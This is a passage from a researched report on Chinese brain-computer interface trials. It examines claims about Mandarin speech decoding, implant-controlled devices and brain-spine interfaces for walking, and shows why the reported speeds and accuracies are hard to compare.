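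The same arithmetic helps interpret figures from Xihu Lingxi, a company that grew out of Westlake University in Hangzhou. According to the Hangzhou newspaper Dushi Kuaibao (2026), in clinical experiments in Zhejiang province the company's implanted system identifies more than 70% of single characters and more than 50% of sentences of four to eight characters. If errors were independent, a system with 70% character accuracy would get 24% of four-character sentences and 6% of eight-character sentences entirely correct. Either the company's language model corrects many errors, or the 50% is the share of correct characters within sentences rather than the share of entirely correct sentences.

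### NeuroXess's 300 characters a minute

NeuroXess (2025) announced the results of the Huashan study in a January 2025 press release, ten months before the paper appeared. It said that a woman "unable to move or speak" had thought of a New Year greeting, which a computer then read from her mind. But ALS News Today's *BCI technology may give voice to Mandarin speakers with paralysis* identifies her as the woman in the published study, who read aloud throughout. The system decoded the brain activity that accompanies speech, which is impressive but far from reading a silent thought in a paralysed person.

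NeuroXess's most striking speed claim has changed over time. Liu reported in *Shanghai startup NeuroXess takes on Musk's Neuralink with flexible cortical electrode implants* (undated, but it must have appeared after June 2025) that the company had decoded Chinese at about half the speed of normal speech. At that point, the company was only projecting that AI-assisted models could eventually raise this to about 307 characters a minute.

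In May 2026, NeuroXess announced that a different patient with epilepsy had produced 300 characters a minute, according to the trade publication Inside BCI (*Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026). China Daily's interview with the company's founder, Tao Hu, *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2*, which was out by 11 June, gives the speed as more than 300 characters a minute, "roughly twice the pace of ordinary speech". It places the result in a 2025 trial with Huashan, in which patients in Shanghai and Fuzhou held what the company called the first long-distance "thought conversation" between two people.

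The interview article gives no accuracy or vocabulary size for this conversation, and it does not state whether the patients spoke aloud or whether an LLM completed their sentences. NeuroXess has not published the result, as Inside BCI notes, so nobody outside the company can check what the figure measures.

At 300 characters a minute, each character takes a fifth of a second. The decoder in the 2025 study used a full second of brain signal for each syllable and relied on pauses between syllables, so the company would have needed a substantially different method. If the company calculated the speed from latency, as Qian and colleagues did, a processing time of 0.195 seconds per character would give about 307 characters a minute, however slowly the patient spoke. The system might also have chosen whole sentences from a list, and picking a 15-character sentence every three seconds would give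 300 characters a minute.

The patients may also have simply talked fast. ALS News Today describes the system in the 2025 study as about five times slower than a typical Chinese speaker. If that refers to the paper's 49.7 characters a minute, typical speech is about 250 characters a minute, and 300 is only slightly faster. Many people with epilepsy can speak at that pace but a person with advanced ALS cannot, so even a genuine 300 in an epilepsy patient would be weak evidence of the speed that the intended users could reach.

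Tao also said in the interview that AI is turning BCIs into a technology that can "generalize across patients" without calibration for each one. The published speech study offers no evidence of this because it had only one participant. Qian and colleagues list as future work a model trained on several people and then adjusted to each new patient.

### Beinao-1: a short word list in a patient with ALS

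Beinao-1's first speech result was much more modest, but it came from one of the people these devices are meant to help. In March 2025, doctors at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing announced the first human implantations of the 128-channel device. China Daily reported that it allowed a patient who had lost the ability to speak to communicate. Inside BCI identifies the patient as a 67-year-old woman with ALS and says the electrodes were placed outside the dura. The team reported 52% accuracy in real time on a limited set of words.

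This score is not directly comparable with the 61.5% that the NeuroXess system reached without a language model, because the Beijing system had to identify words from a list, while the NeuroXess system had to identify characters in sentences. But the woman in Beijing could no longer speak, so her team could not use her voice to mark exactly when each word began or to check that she had attempted the right one. Her electrodes also recorded from outside the dura, which blurs the signal.

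More than a year later, in June 2026, the vocabulary was still just under 100 common words. A list this size can be very useful if it contains "pain", "water" and "toilet". Guessing would be right only about 1% of the time, but even at 52% accuracy nearly half the words would be wrong, and the patient would need a quick way to reject them. The June report gives no updated accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much the system has improved.

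China Daily called the patient "aphasic". Aphasia is a loss of language itself, usually after a stroke, and can leave a person unable to find or arrange words. ALS mainly destroys the pathway from the brain to the muscles. Patients usually still know what they want to say, and their motor cortex still produces commands for the decoder to read. A decoder that relies on these commands may therefore do little for someone with aphasia. Qian and colleagues suggest that helping patients with large strokes could require recordings from brain areas that process meaning and grammar.

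### Two implants for Mandarin

The strongest reported result so far comes from a 53-year-old woman with ALS, surnamed Li. Her speech became slurred in 2024, and by the time of the trial her husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said. On 1 September 2026, surgeons at Huashan placed two wireless implants in her brain. Huashan and Fudan University announced the results at a briefing on 26 November with StairMed, ShanghaiTech University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain science centre in Shanghai.

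StairMed made both implants, which have ultra-flexible electrodes that penetrate the brain tissue. Each records 256 channels. One sits in an area that carries commands for the movements that form speech sounds, and the other in an area that carries commands for tone. A decoder estimates syllables and tones separately and then combines them, much as in the NeuroXess study. Lu Junfeng, the Huashan neurosurgeon who presented the results, also co-wrote that study.

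In earlier Mandarin work, the electrodes were poorly placed to record tone. Li's surgeons could place the second implant's electrodes specifically for speech, because they were not looking for the source of seizures.

Li began training a week after the operation. According to China Science Daily (2026), she started with 500 sentences of greetings and everyday talk, and moved on to saying whatever she liked. After she had trained for more than a month, the team tested her on free expression that could in theory include any Chinese character. China Education News (2026) reports that the system decoded more than 95% of characters correctly at about 80 characters a minute when Li tried to speak aloud, and more than 90% at about 110 a minute when she spoke silently. The system also reads the text out in a copy of her voice from before her illness.

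The last step in this system's decoding is an LLM, a Chinese model with tens of billions of parameters that the team has not named. It receives the decoded speech sounds, uses the context to work out which characters they stand for, and corrects the result, all live for a patient. Yuan and colleagues used an LLM for the same task offline.

The team has not reported how accurate the system is without the LLM, so the LLM's contribution is unknown. It is probably large, given how many homophones Mandarin has. If the 95% holds up, much of the accuracy must also come from the electrodes and the neural decoder, because language models could do little with poor candidates in the offline experiments, and free conversation is much harder for an LLM to predict than a fixed list of sentences.

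The team has also not said how much the second implant contributes. It could measure this by decoding the same speech with the tone channels switched off. The comparison matters to future patients because each additional implant means more electrodes in the brain. An LLM can often infer tones from context, so the second implant might improve accuracy only slightly. But it might be essential for short phrases and names, where context helps little.

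A more basic difficulty is knowing what Li meant to say. In a reading test, the correct text is on the screen, but in free expression someone has to establish it, and most people can no longer understand her speech. The team might have asked her to choose a sentence beforehand or to confirm the output afterwards. Confirmation is easier for a tired patient but less strict, since she may accept a fluent sentence that is close to what she intended. Press accounts of the briefing don't explain which method the team used or how many sentences it tested.

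It is also unclear whether Li moved her lips when speaking silently. China Science Daily describes her as trying to say the words in her mind, while China Education News and Inside BCI report that she moved her lips slightly. Mouthing words involves real movement commands, which are usually easier to decode than purely imagined speech. Mouthing would also explain why Li was faster when silent, because she would not have to control her breath and voice, which ALS makes slow and tiring. If the system needs lip movement, it may work less well as her paralysis advances.

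Mao Ying, Huashan's president, said that this first case had "preliminarily" verified the technology's safety and effectiveness. If the accuracy figures are sound, there is reasonable evidence that it works for one person. The evidence for safety is much weaker, because fewer than three months had passed since the operation. The trial was also described as China's first of a wireless, invasive Chinese-language BCI. Without the word "invasive", that claim would be wrong, because Beinao-1, a wireless device whose electrodes do not enter the brain, decoded Chinese speech in 2025.

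Li is the first of four people the team plans to include in this feasibility trial. StairMed's entry on the American trial register ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT07647315) appears to cover the same programme. It also lists a planned enrolment of four people with speech disorders, each followed for 12 months. Lu said the results would decide whether a registration trial follows. The team also hopes to extend the technology to people with aphasia after a stroke, but better decoding of mouth and larynx commands would not be enough for many of them.

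### Why the speeds cannot be ranked

| Result | Participant | Type of speech | Vocabulary | Role of the language model | Characters per minute | Accuracy | Publication status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, 2025 | Woman of 43 with epilepsy, able to speak | Reading aloud | Five fixed sentences | 3-gram model helps choose characters | 49.7, calculated from latency | 73.1% of characters (61.5% without the model) | Journal paper |
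| NeuroXess, 2026 claim | Another patient with epilepsy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Over 300 | Not stated | Unpublished |
| Beinao-1, 2025 | Woman of 67 with ALS | Not stated | Limited set of words | Not stated | Not stated | 52% | Press reports |
| Xihu Lingxi, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Built on 407 syllables | Helps turn syllables into sentences | 30 | Over 70% of single characters | Press report |
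| Huashan and StairMed, 2026, voiced | Woman of 53 with ALS | Trying to speak aloud | Open | LLM chooses and corrects characters | About 80 | Over 95% of characters | Announced, no paper |
| Huashan and StairMed, 2026, silent | Same woman | Silent speech | Open | Same LLM | About 110 | Over 90% of characters | Announced, no paper |

The speeds in the table range from 30 to over 300 characters a minute, but they don't all measure the same thing. Latency is the delay before the output appears, while communication speed is how much a person can communicate in a minute. Xihu Lingxi's system reportedly decodes with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds. That would allow 6,000 characters a minute if delay were the only limit, but the company gives its input speed as 30 characters a minute.

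The start-up INSIDE, which also tested its system at Huashan, reported that the system could produce a complete sentence in under half a second. For a ten-character sentence, that would be more than 1,200 characters a minute, so the figure clearly does not describe how fast anyone talked. Short delays make conversation easier, but they do not help a patient produce words faster.

Vocabulary also affects speed. Choosing one of five known sentences takes about 2.3 bits of information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), however long the sentence is. A system with such a list can print a long sentence as soon as it recognises the opening, which inflates its speed in characters per minute. In free conversation the patient has to supply far more information, so decoding 80 characters a minute may be a greater achievement than decoding 300 from a short list.

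Li's speed is also hard to compare with that of existing aids. Science and Technology Daily (2026) puts the fastest current aids for people who cannot speak at about 50 characters a minute and normal speech at more than 150. Inside BCI, reporting on the same announcement, gives fewer than 40 for aids such as eye tracking. Li's 80 to 110 characters a minute would be faster than either figure, but her team has not published a test in which she used both the implant and an eye tracker for the same task. Casey Harrell's English-language implant averages 56 words a minute in everyday use, but comparing that with Li's speed is harder still because there is no fixed number of Chinese characters to an English word.

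If Li ignores mistakes, silent speech is clearly faster for her than trying to speak aloud. She produces about 99 correct characters a minute and up to 11 wrong ones in silent mode, compared with about 76 correct and up to four wrong when she tries to speak aloud. If she corrects every mistake and each correction takes five seconds, her silent speed falls to about 57 characters a minute and her voiced speed to 60, assuming accuracies of exactly 90% and 95%. The two modes are equally fast when a correction takes about four seconds, so the better mode for her depends partly on how quickly the phone app lets her fix a wrong character.

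## Company demonstrations of device control

Many people with a high spinal cord injury can still speak, so they have little use for a speech decoder but need a way to move things. Chinese companies have connected implants in such patients to cursors, wheelchairs, powered gloves and robots, and have publicised the results in a series of demonstrations since December 2025. Almost all the figures come from the companies, directly or through news reports.

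### NeuroXess's first fully implanted patient

On 30 October 2025, surgeons at Huashan put NeuroXess's fully implanted system into a 28-year-old man who had been paralysed below the shoulders for eight years. The fullest account is in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2025). He moved to an ordinary ward the next day, and the team first switched the implant on five days after the operation. In that session he browsed the web, clicked on targets and played videos, according to Pandaily's *One of Only Two Worldwide, a First in China* (2025). Xinhua counts the five days from the start of training instead.

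After about two months of training, he could win online games of Snake and beat Tao Hu, the company's founder, at a coin-collecting game. He also moved individual fingers with an air-powered glove and operated a wheelchair and a humanoid robot.

The battery sits under the skin of the chest because it gives off heat, which is more dangerous next to the brain. Surgeons can also reach it there without reopening the skull. The implant sends data wirelessly and charges through the skin from a pad, so it has no cable or socket through which an infection could enter.

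Tao told Xinmin Evening News that two hours of charging covered a day's training. The man was then training for an hour each morning and an hour each afternoon, so he needed about an hour of charging for each hour of use. This only just meets the industry minimum reported by the newspaper, that charging should take no longer than use. The battery may well last longer than two hours, but the published accounts don't include its full running time, which someone who depends on a wheelchair all day would need to know.

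### What 5.2 bits a second means

The main performance figure for this patient is 5.2 bits a second. Researchers usually calculate the bit rate of cursor control from a test in which the user selects targets on a grid:

B = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time

Here *N* is the number of targets and the time is in seconds. The logarithm makes each selection count for more when there are more targets, since picking one square out of hundreds conveys more information than picking one out of four. The formula uses *N* − 1 because it treats one target as a delete key. It subtracts incorrect selections because the user would need another selection to delete each one.

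None of the accounts gives the size of the grid. If it had 900 targets, in 30 rows of 30, each net selection (correct minus wrong) would count for log2(899), or about 9.81 bits. A rate of 5.2 bits a second would then equal 0.53 net selections a second, or about 32 a minute. The man could reach that with 32 correct selections and none wrong, or with 36 correct and four wrong. If the grid had 36 targets, the same bit rate would mean about 61 net selections a minute.

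Xu writes that at this speed a user can select dozens of characters or commands a minute. That is true of letters, but each Chinese character takes several selections. To type the character for "home" in pinyin, a user picks *j*, *i* and *a*, then chooses the character from a list. At four selections per character, 32 selections a minute would produce eight characters, about a tenth of the speed that Huashan and StairMed reported for their speech implant. Software that predicts whole words would make typing considerably faster, so a language model could help even a patient whose implant controls only a cursor.

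It is also unclear how often the man worked at this speed. Xinmin Evening News reports that he reached 5.2 bits a second in standard tests after systematic training, while Pandaily's *Safe, Wireless, and Fully Inside* (2025) calls it a peak. A peak may come from a single good run, but patients need to know the speed on an average day.

A bit rate is more informative than a percentage alone. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026), a sceptical commentary, repeats NeuroXess's later figures for two patients. The 28-year-old had a "decoding accuracy" of 96.1% after more than six months, and a 26-year-old man in Nanchang had 91.2% after four months. These percentages mean little without the number of options and the time each choice took. For example, someone who picks among four directions every five seconds and is right 96% of the time conveys only about 0.3 bits a second.

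### A chess game between two cities

In June 2026, two NeuroXess patients played Chinese chess against each other, one in Shanghai and the other 800 kilometres away in Nanchang. Yicai Global (2026) reports that one moved pieces on a virtual board and the other used an exoskeleton hand, a powered device that moves the wearer's fingers. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* identifies the man in Nanchang as Deng, a former art teacher, and shows the game in a video supplied by NeuroXess.

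Choosing a chess move takes very little information. A position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits, which a patient working at 5.2 bits per second could enter in roughly one second. NeuroXess gives a delay of under 50 milliseconds in Jiemian News' *NeuroXess completes remote chess test using brain-computer interface*, but a short delay also matters little in a game where players stop to think.

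Deng had the harder task, because he had to grip a small piece and place it on the right point. The company didn't say in its statement how many pieces he dropped or misplaced, how long the game lasted or whether anyone helped.

### The SimLife outing

NeuroXess has built a test site called SimLife, where patients practise everyday tasks and the company collects their brain data. On 16 November 2026, it released results for one man with high-level paralysis who had practised going out, shopping, managing at home and socialising there with an unspecified "AI system". Jiemian News's *脑虎披露“三全”脑机接口最新进展* (2026) reports that the system recognised which device he wanted almost 100% of the time when he switched between several, and that he picked up small objects with a powered glove in more than 95% of attempts. For continuous tasks "such as leaving home, avoiding obstacles and moving forward",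 he succeeded at the first attempt 84% of the time.

Nexithon Technologies describes the man leaving his apartment, passing a gate, finding a shelf in a shop and paying, and treats 84% as the success rate for the whole trip. Jiemian's wording doesn't clearly support this. It doesn't list shopping or payment among the tasks behind the figure, which could be the rate for a complete sequence or an average over separate tasks. If each of three tasks succeeded 84% of the time, independently, the man would complete all three in a row about 59% of the time. If 84% is the rate for completing all three, each task would have succeeded about 94% of the time, assuming the tasks were independent and equally reliable.

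The number of attempts is missing too. If the 84% came from 21 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 94%. With 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 76% and 90%. It would also help to know what happened in the other 16% of attempts, because a failure could mean anything from needing a second try to get through a door to hitting an obstacle, which could injure someone.

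The delay of under 50 milliseconds is the time between receiving the neural signal and issuing a command. It excludes the time the man takes to decide where to go and the time the wheelchair takes to respond.

### StairMed's patients at work

StairMed announced on 30 July 2026 that three patients with high-level paralysis had returned to work (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*). One uses an online retailer's logistics system to call customers, confirm orders and make sure goods arrive. The other two watch videos from vending machines and label what customers have taken. StairMed says its patients can work for three to four hours without a break.

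Journalists have seen some of this firsthand. The Xinhua reporters Sun and Li (2026) visited the three patients and describe the same jobs in *探秘AI新势力*. Seven months earlier, China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids paralyzed patients* (2025) had reported on a man with an implant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a corporate partner, who worked as an "intern product sorter", checking the accuracy of the AI in vending machines. His job is so similar to theirs that he may be one of StairMed's three patients.

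Three or four hours of useful work would be a real achievement for someone who cannot move their hands, and it is a better sign of endurance than a short game. But none of these accounts mentions pay, weekly hours or whether the employer would keep the patients on without the publicity. They also don't compare the patients' labelling speed and error rate with those of other workers, though both would be easy to measure.

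StairMed reports a speed of 380 bits a minute for its patients, or 6.3 bits a second, which is higher than NeuroXess's 5.2. Neither company has published the details of its test, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the implants. In the same announcement, StairMed describes cursor control as both "close to" the speed of ordinary people using their hands and equal to or better than it, but gives no figure for ordinary people.

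StairMed's comparison of delays is more misleading. The company compares its implant's delay of under 50 milliseconds with an average human reaction time of 200 milliseconds. But reaction time includes noticing something and deciding what to do. A person with an implant still has to do both, and the implant's delay is added to the time they take.

### Shared control

When a patient steers a wheelchair directly, the decoder has to supply every turn and stop. With shared control, the patient chooses a goal and a machine works out some or all of the movements. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *From mind to machine* (2026) describes a robot dog that works this way. The user wears electrodes on the scalp and sends a command by thought, and the dog plans a route, avoids obstacles and walks to the chosen place by itself.

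NeuroXess uses a program called XessOS to connect its decoder to other devices. Shanghai Securities News (2026) describes how a patient used it to control devices in a room in September 2026. His smart glasses mapped the room, identified the part he was interested in and listed the devices there that he could control. He selected one and confirmed his choice through the implant. XessOS then turned the choice into an instruction for the bed or the lamp.

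Choosing a device and a setting takes very little information from the brain. Picking one of eight devices takes three bits, picking one of four settings takes two, and a yes-or-no confirmation takes one. At 5.2 bits a second, those six bits take just over a second to send. With an autopilot wheelchair, the user can pick one of 16 destinations with four bits, and the chair can then drive for five minutes and make hundreds of small corrections without any further signal from the brain.

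Some assistants also help infer what the user wants. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined scalp recordings with a camera-based AI that interprets the user's direction and intention as they act. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* reports that people finished tasks significantly faster with it. Such an assistant combines a noisy movement signal with an expectation about what the person probably wants, roughly as a language model does for speech. Both can go wrong by giving that expectation too much weight. For example, an assistant may take a man to the kitchen because he nearly always goes there, when he is trying to reach the front door.

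Shared control is mostly good for the patient, because steering by thought for an hour is tiring and a wheelchair that stops before a kerb is safer. But it makes a demonstration much harder to interpret. If the SimLife wheelchair avoided obstacles by itself, part of the 84% is due to the wheelchair, and NeuroXess has not said which decisions the man made and which the AI system made. The company could measure the effect of the assistance by repeating the same route with it switched off, as speech researchers do to measure a language model's contribution.

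As a machine does more of the work, it needs less signal from the brain, which weakens the companies' case for surgery. The dog in Xi'an needs only a scalp recording. An implant is most clearly better for tasks that need fast, continuous control, such as moving a cursor or playing a racing game, so the games are in some ways better evidence for the implant than the shopping trip.

### What the AI models did

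The September demonstration is the only one for which published accounts describe what a large AI model did. The patient, whom Shanghai Securities News calls Xiao Jia, had studied animation before an accident in 2021 injured his spinal cord at the neck. He received the NeuroXess implant in April 2026. He used it to make a rough sketch of a game character and enter written prompts. The AI model produced several designs, and AI software turned the one he picked into a digital model for a 3D printer. He designed a lighter fingertip sleeve for his tablet in much the same way, because the one he had was awkward to put on.

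NeuroXess has not named the model. It produced pictures, so it may have been an image generator rather than an LLM alone. Either way, the patient used it as an assistant after drawing a rough sketch by guiding the cursor with the implant, so the sketch shows more about the implant than the finished figurine does. Jiemian (2026) reported on the same demonstration that these uses are still at the stage of clinical exploration.

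The other claims are vaguer. Pandaily's account of the December announcement says NeuroXess had "deeply integrated" AI foundation models into its system, but it links them to speech decoding, not to the cursor or the wheelchair. Xinmin Evening News says NeuroXess's recording from a wide area of the brain gives large AI models richer signals to learn from, but the benefit it describes is better neural decoders. The reports on the chess game and StairMed's workers mention no LLM, and Jiemian's report on SimLife says only that an AI system took part. None of these accounts describes an LLM helping to decode an intended movement.

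### Everyday tasks and laboratory scores

The companies have good reasons to test everyday tasks. A laboratory test of cursor control leaves out much of what makes an implant hard to live with, including noise, distraction and the need to switch between devices, so a patient with an excellent bit rate at a desk might still be unable to cross a street. The Chinese Academy of Sciences team encountered such problems when it moved from computer cursors to wheelchairs and robot dogs. According to China Daily, it had to develop a decoder that could pick out useful signals in noisy surroundings and a way to keep the decoder's input consistent from day to day.

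Shan Chunlei, a rehabilitation specialist in Shanghai, argues in Xinmin Evening News that playing online with other people is a legitimate goal in itself, because rehabilitation aims to restore a person's social and emotional life as well as movement. Tao says in the same article that BCIs should solve patients' real problems and not be "a tool for showing off". Bit rate doesn't measure whether someone has friends to play with or can turn off the light without calling a nurse.

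The demonstrations show that these tasks are possible, which would have been in doubt for several of them a few years ago. They don't show how well the devices usually work. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell's speech implant reached over 99% word accuracy in controlled tests, and that in two years of use at home he rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. The companies behind the Chinese demonstrations have published no comparable figures for device control.

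It is also hard to tell how typical the publicized patients are. Sun and Li report that StairMed's trials had reached 23 cases by August 2026, but only three people appear in the publicity. NeuroXess had carried out 54 early exploratory cases by December 2025, according to Xu, but has shown the public only a handful. Some of the other patients may have had earlier devices or may still have been in training, so their absence doesn't mean that their implants failed. But doctors running other Chinese trials say that results vary. Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, told the Economic Observer (2026) that not every patient benefits. The hospital had 300 to 400 people with spinal cord injuries in its database and enrolled only about ten after several rounds of screening.

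The most important missing comparison is with devices that don't require surgery. None of the companies has published a test in which the same patient did the same task with an implant and with one of these devices. StairMed's logistics worker talks to customers on the telephone, so he could presumably control a computer by voice. Others could use an eye tracker or a joystick held in the mouth. An implant may still be better, since voice control is slow for moving a cursor and awkward in a shared room, and eye tracking is tiring.

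Such comparisons are feasible. In *Control of a commercial vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, a 2025 study, a paralysed man in California used an implant to drive a car in Michigan. In separate laboratory tests, he reacted at least as quickly and precisely as able-bodied people doing the same tasks with a computer mouse. NeuroXess could have its patient repeat the outing at SimLife with the same wheelchair and AI system, using his voice instead of the implant. Tao told Xu that a product without "a clear, irreplaceable advantage" would not be commercially viable, and this test would show whether the implant has one.

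## Small trials that aim to restore walking

Since 2025, several Chinese hospitals have tried to restore walking in people with spinal cord injuries by linking their brain signals to the spinal cord, a robotic exoskeleton or both. The hospitals have reported that a handful of patients took steps, mostly with a harness, a walker or crutches. It is hard to tell how much the brain link contributed, because nearly all of these patients also received electrical stimulation of the spinal cord and intensive training, which can restore some walking without it.

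### From intention to step

Most spinal cord injuries spare the nerve cells lower down that control the leg muscles, but interrupt the brain's commands to them. A brain-spine interface carries those commands around the injury. *Brain-spine interface* (Sivan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. Electrodes record from the leg area of the motor cortex, near the midline at the top of the head. A decoder uses the signals to predict a joint movement, such as bending the hip, or a phase of the gait, such as the foot leaving the ground. Electrodes over the lower spinal cord then deliver pulses timed to that movement. The pulses excite sensory nerve fibres where they enter the cord, and these fibres activate the cells that control the muscles. The patient sees or feels the leg move and adjusts the next attempt, and engineers retrain the decoder when its performance declines.

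The decoded intention can instead trigger an exoskeleton, a motorised frame strapped to the legs. The decoder then only has to detect that the wearer wants to take a step, which can be done with a cap of scalp electrodes. At Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan, a 36-year-old woman whose left side was paralysed after brain tumour surgery trained this way. Zhang (2026), in *Wuhan-developed non-invasive BCI platform helps brain tumor patient regain walking ability*, reports that she could walk and climb stairs unaided in less than a month. However, people often regain movement after brain surgery without such training. An exoskeleton can also carry someone whose legs contribute nothing, so the distance a person walks in one doesn't measure recovery.

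Many people with severe injuries cannot feel their legs and have to watch their feet. In the United States, UC Irvine (2026) and its partners built an exoskeleton system that lets users control their steps and feel artificial leg sensations through stimulation of the sensory cortex. Brown University's *Electrical stimulation can restore ability to move limbs, receive sensory feedback* (2026) describes how researchers stimulated the spinal cord below the injury to produce movement and above it to produce sensation. Published accounts of the Chinese walking systems mention no comparable artificial feedback.

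### The Swiss and French system

The first person to walk with a brain-spine interface was a 38-year-old man who had injured his neck in a cycling accident ten years earlier. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023) describes how surgeons in Lausanne replaced two five-centimetre-wide discs of his skull with implants developed in Grenoble. Each implant had 64 electrodes resting on the dura, and the system used 32 of them. A headset powered the implants and passed their signals to a portable computer, which updated the spinal stimulation every 0.3 seconds.

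The decoder could distinguish seven states: rest, and movement of the hip, knee or ankle on either side. It was right 74% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 14% of the time. For walking, the researchers used a simpler version that controlled each leg's swing and weight support and took about five minutes to calibrate. The man could then walk with crutches, climb stairs and cross uneven ground. After 40 training sessions, he could also walk ten metres with crutches while the system was off.

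His injury was incomplete, so some signals still passed through it, and he had already regained basic stepping in an earlier trial of spinal stimulation alone. On a scale from 0 to 20 for how much help a person needs to walk ten metres, his score rose from 6 (a walker, leg braces and a helper) to 16 (two crutches). But the researchers recorded the 6 before the earlier trial, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the brain link.

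### Fudan's four patients

According to the Shanghai news site The Paper (2026), Jia Fumin's team at Fudan University in Shanghai simplified the operation by combining recording, decoding and stimulation in a single implanted device, whereas the Swiss system needed two devices in the skull and a third for the spine. Two electrodes about a millimetre in diameter pick up signals from the motor area. Before surgery, the team uses magnetic resonance images to map each patient's spinal nerve roots, whose positions vary from person to person. The Swiss team had also used personalised models of the spine, but the Fudan team automated much of the work and released its data and models, as the university's newspaper (2024) reported.

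The smaller implant probably captures less information about movement, because its two thin electrodes sample much less of the cortex than two grids do. The signals may be enough to tell a left step from a right one but not to control each joint. Fudan has not published decoding accuracy for its patients.

Surgeons at Zhongshan and Huashan hospitals operated on four men between 8 January and 3 March 2025. The first, whom the accounts call Lin, was 34 and had lost the use of his legs in a fall two years earlier. On day 3 after surgery he could move both legs by brain control, and on day 10 he took steps while a harness held part of his weight. On day 14 he walked more than five metres in a standing frame. The Fujian newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao (2025) reported that by day 49 he could use a walker on his own, though still in the harness, and needed less stimulation to lift his legs than when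 he left hospital.

Some early reports claimed much more than this. CGTN (2025) said that a patient could stand and walk within 24 hours of surgery, but 复旦大学's *复旦AI4S突破* (2025), in the university's own newspaper, gives the first-day achievement as three participants lifting their legs while lying in bed. China Daily's *Novel surgery helps paralyzed patients get back on their feet* (2025) said the operations had "restored their ability to walk independently". A day earlier, Zhou's *Four paralyzed men in China undergo breakthrough surgery* (2025) had described independent walking as the ultimate goal, which is consistent with one man needing a frame to walk five metres.

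The 2026 update in The Paper adds a year of follow-up. All the patients could still step under brain control with walking aids, and some could use muscles they had previously struggled to control, even with the stimulation off. These results are encouraging, but the team has released no distances or walking scores for the other three men. The team also appears not to have published a paper on the trial, and it calls Lin's paraplegia "total" without giving a standard injury grade.

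The start-up Wiraxon is commercialising the system. Fudan University's *Fudan’s Brain-Spine Interface Granted US FDA’s Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2025) reports that the system has entered a US programme that speeds up development and review, but entry is not approval for sale. In the same article, Jia hopes that by 2030 paralysed patients will be able to run, even if 100 metres takes them ten minutes, which is about an eighth of normal walking speed.

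### Beinao-1 with stimulation and an exoskeleton

Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing combines both approaches in a trial registered as *BCI-Assisted SCS-EXS for Gait Optimization*. It plans to enroll three participants who have had a spinal cord injury for at least six months and have stopped improving with ordinary rehabilitation. Surgeons place electrodes over the motor cortex and the lower spinal cord, and the participants then train in an exoskeleton for an hour a day, five days a week, for a year. The trial's commercial partners include NeuCyber (Beijing Xinzhida in Chinese), which makes Beinao-1.

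Published accounts follow only one participant, a man who was 24 when a lorry crushed him in 2020. He received the implants in May 2025. In training, he imagined lifting his left leg. If the decoder recognised the attempt, he felt a current in the leg and the exoskeleton moved it forward. At first each step took many attempts, but by the third month he could take three steps in a row, according to the Economic Observer.

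Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026), which uses a different pseudonym for him, reports that after five months he could move both thighs, lift his lower legs and walk with braces and crutches. His injury grade improved from A to C on a standard scale from A (no feeling or movement in the lowest segments of the cord) to E (normal). At grade C, some movement has returned, but most of the key muscles below the injury are too weak to lift against gravity. The Swiss participant was already at grade C before he received his brain implants. The Beijing patient can also manage his bladder and bowels himself again, which may matter to him as much as walking.

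Xinhua says that he walks "by just imagining the movements in his head". But the accounts of him walking at home mention braces and crutches, not an exoskeleton, and don't say whether the brain implant or the spinal stimulator is switched on. It is therefore unclear whether he has recovered enough control to walk without either device. Neither account says how far he can walk.

Other hospitals use the same combination without opening the skull. At Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, a 52-year-old woman with paralysed legs received a spinal stimulator and trained in an exoskeleton that she controlled through a cap that recorded brain signals from her scalp. She could step with a walker after a month and now walks 200 metres independently, Dushi Kuaibao reports. City News Service describes a similar system at Shanghai Tongji Hospital, where a patient with a complete spinal cord injury at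 chest level stood and walked. Scalp signals are noisier than those from implanted electrodes, but *Real-Time Brain-Computer Interface Control of Walking Exoskeleton with Bilateral Sensory Feedback* (2025) notes that two earlier walking systems with electrodes on the brain's surface decoded signals less accurately than one with electrodes on the scalp.

### What the AI does

The decoder in these systems is a movement model, and none of the published accounts describes a language model, so the term "LLM-powered" does not apply to the walking systems. Fudan also uses AI to reconstruct nerve roots from scans, but that AI isn't a language model either.

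The Swiss decoder does include a hidden Markov model, which works rather like an n-gram model for movements in that it estimates which movement is likely to follow the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder has to choose between standing still and taking a left step. It puts the probability that the man is standing at 90%, and people stay in the same state from one reading to the next nine times out of ten. New brain signals then arrive that fit a step three times as well as standing. This raises the probability of a step to only 40%, so the stimulation doesn't start yet. If the next reading is the same, the probability reaches 68% and the stimulation starts. Requiring more evidence delays the step slightly but makes it less likely that a stray signal will bend the knee of someone who is standing still.

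### What the brain link adds

Work at another hospital in Hangzhou, the Second Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University, gives the best reason to doubt that restoring walking requires a brain link. *成果不断落地临床* (吴, 章 and 鲁, 2026) reports that the hospital has given more than 20 people with spinal cord injuries a stimulator that adjusts its pulses according to feedback from the leg muscles. The newspaper groups this work with brain-computer interfaces, but the system does not record from the brain. Its first user, a 61-year-old man named Jin, stood and walked 15 days after surgery and now walks with a stick. Zhejiang University (2025) says that he had been completely paraplegic since a fall in October 2024, about five months before the operation, so some of his recovery may have been natural.

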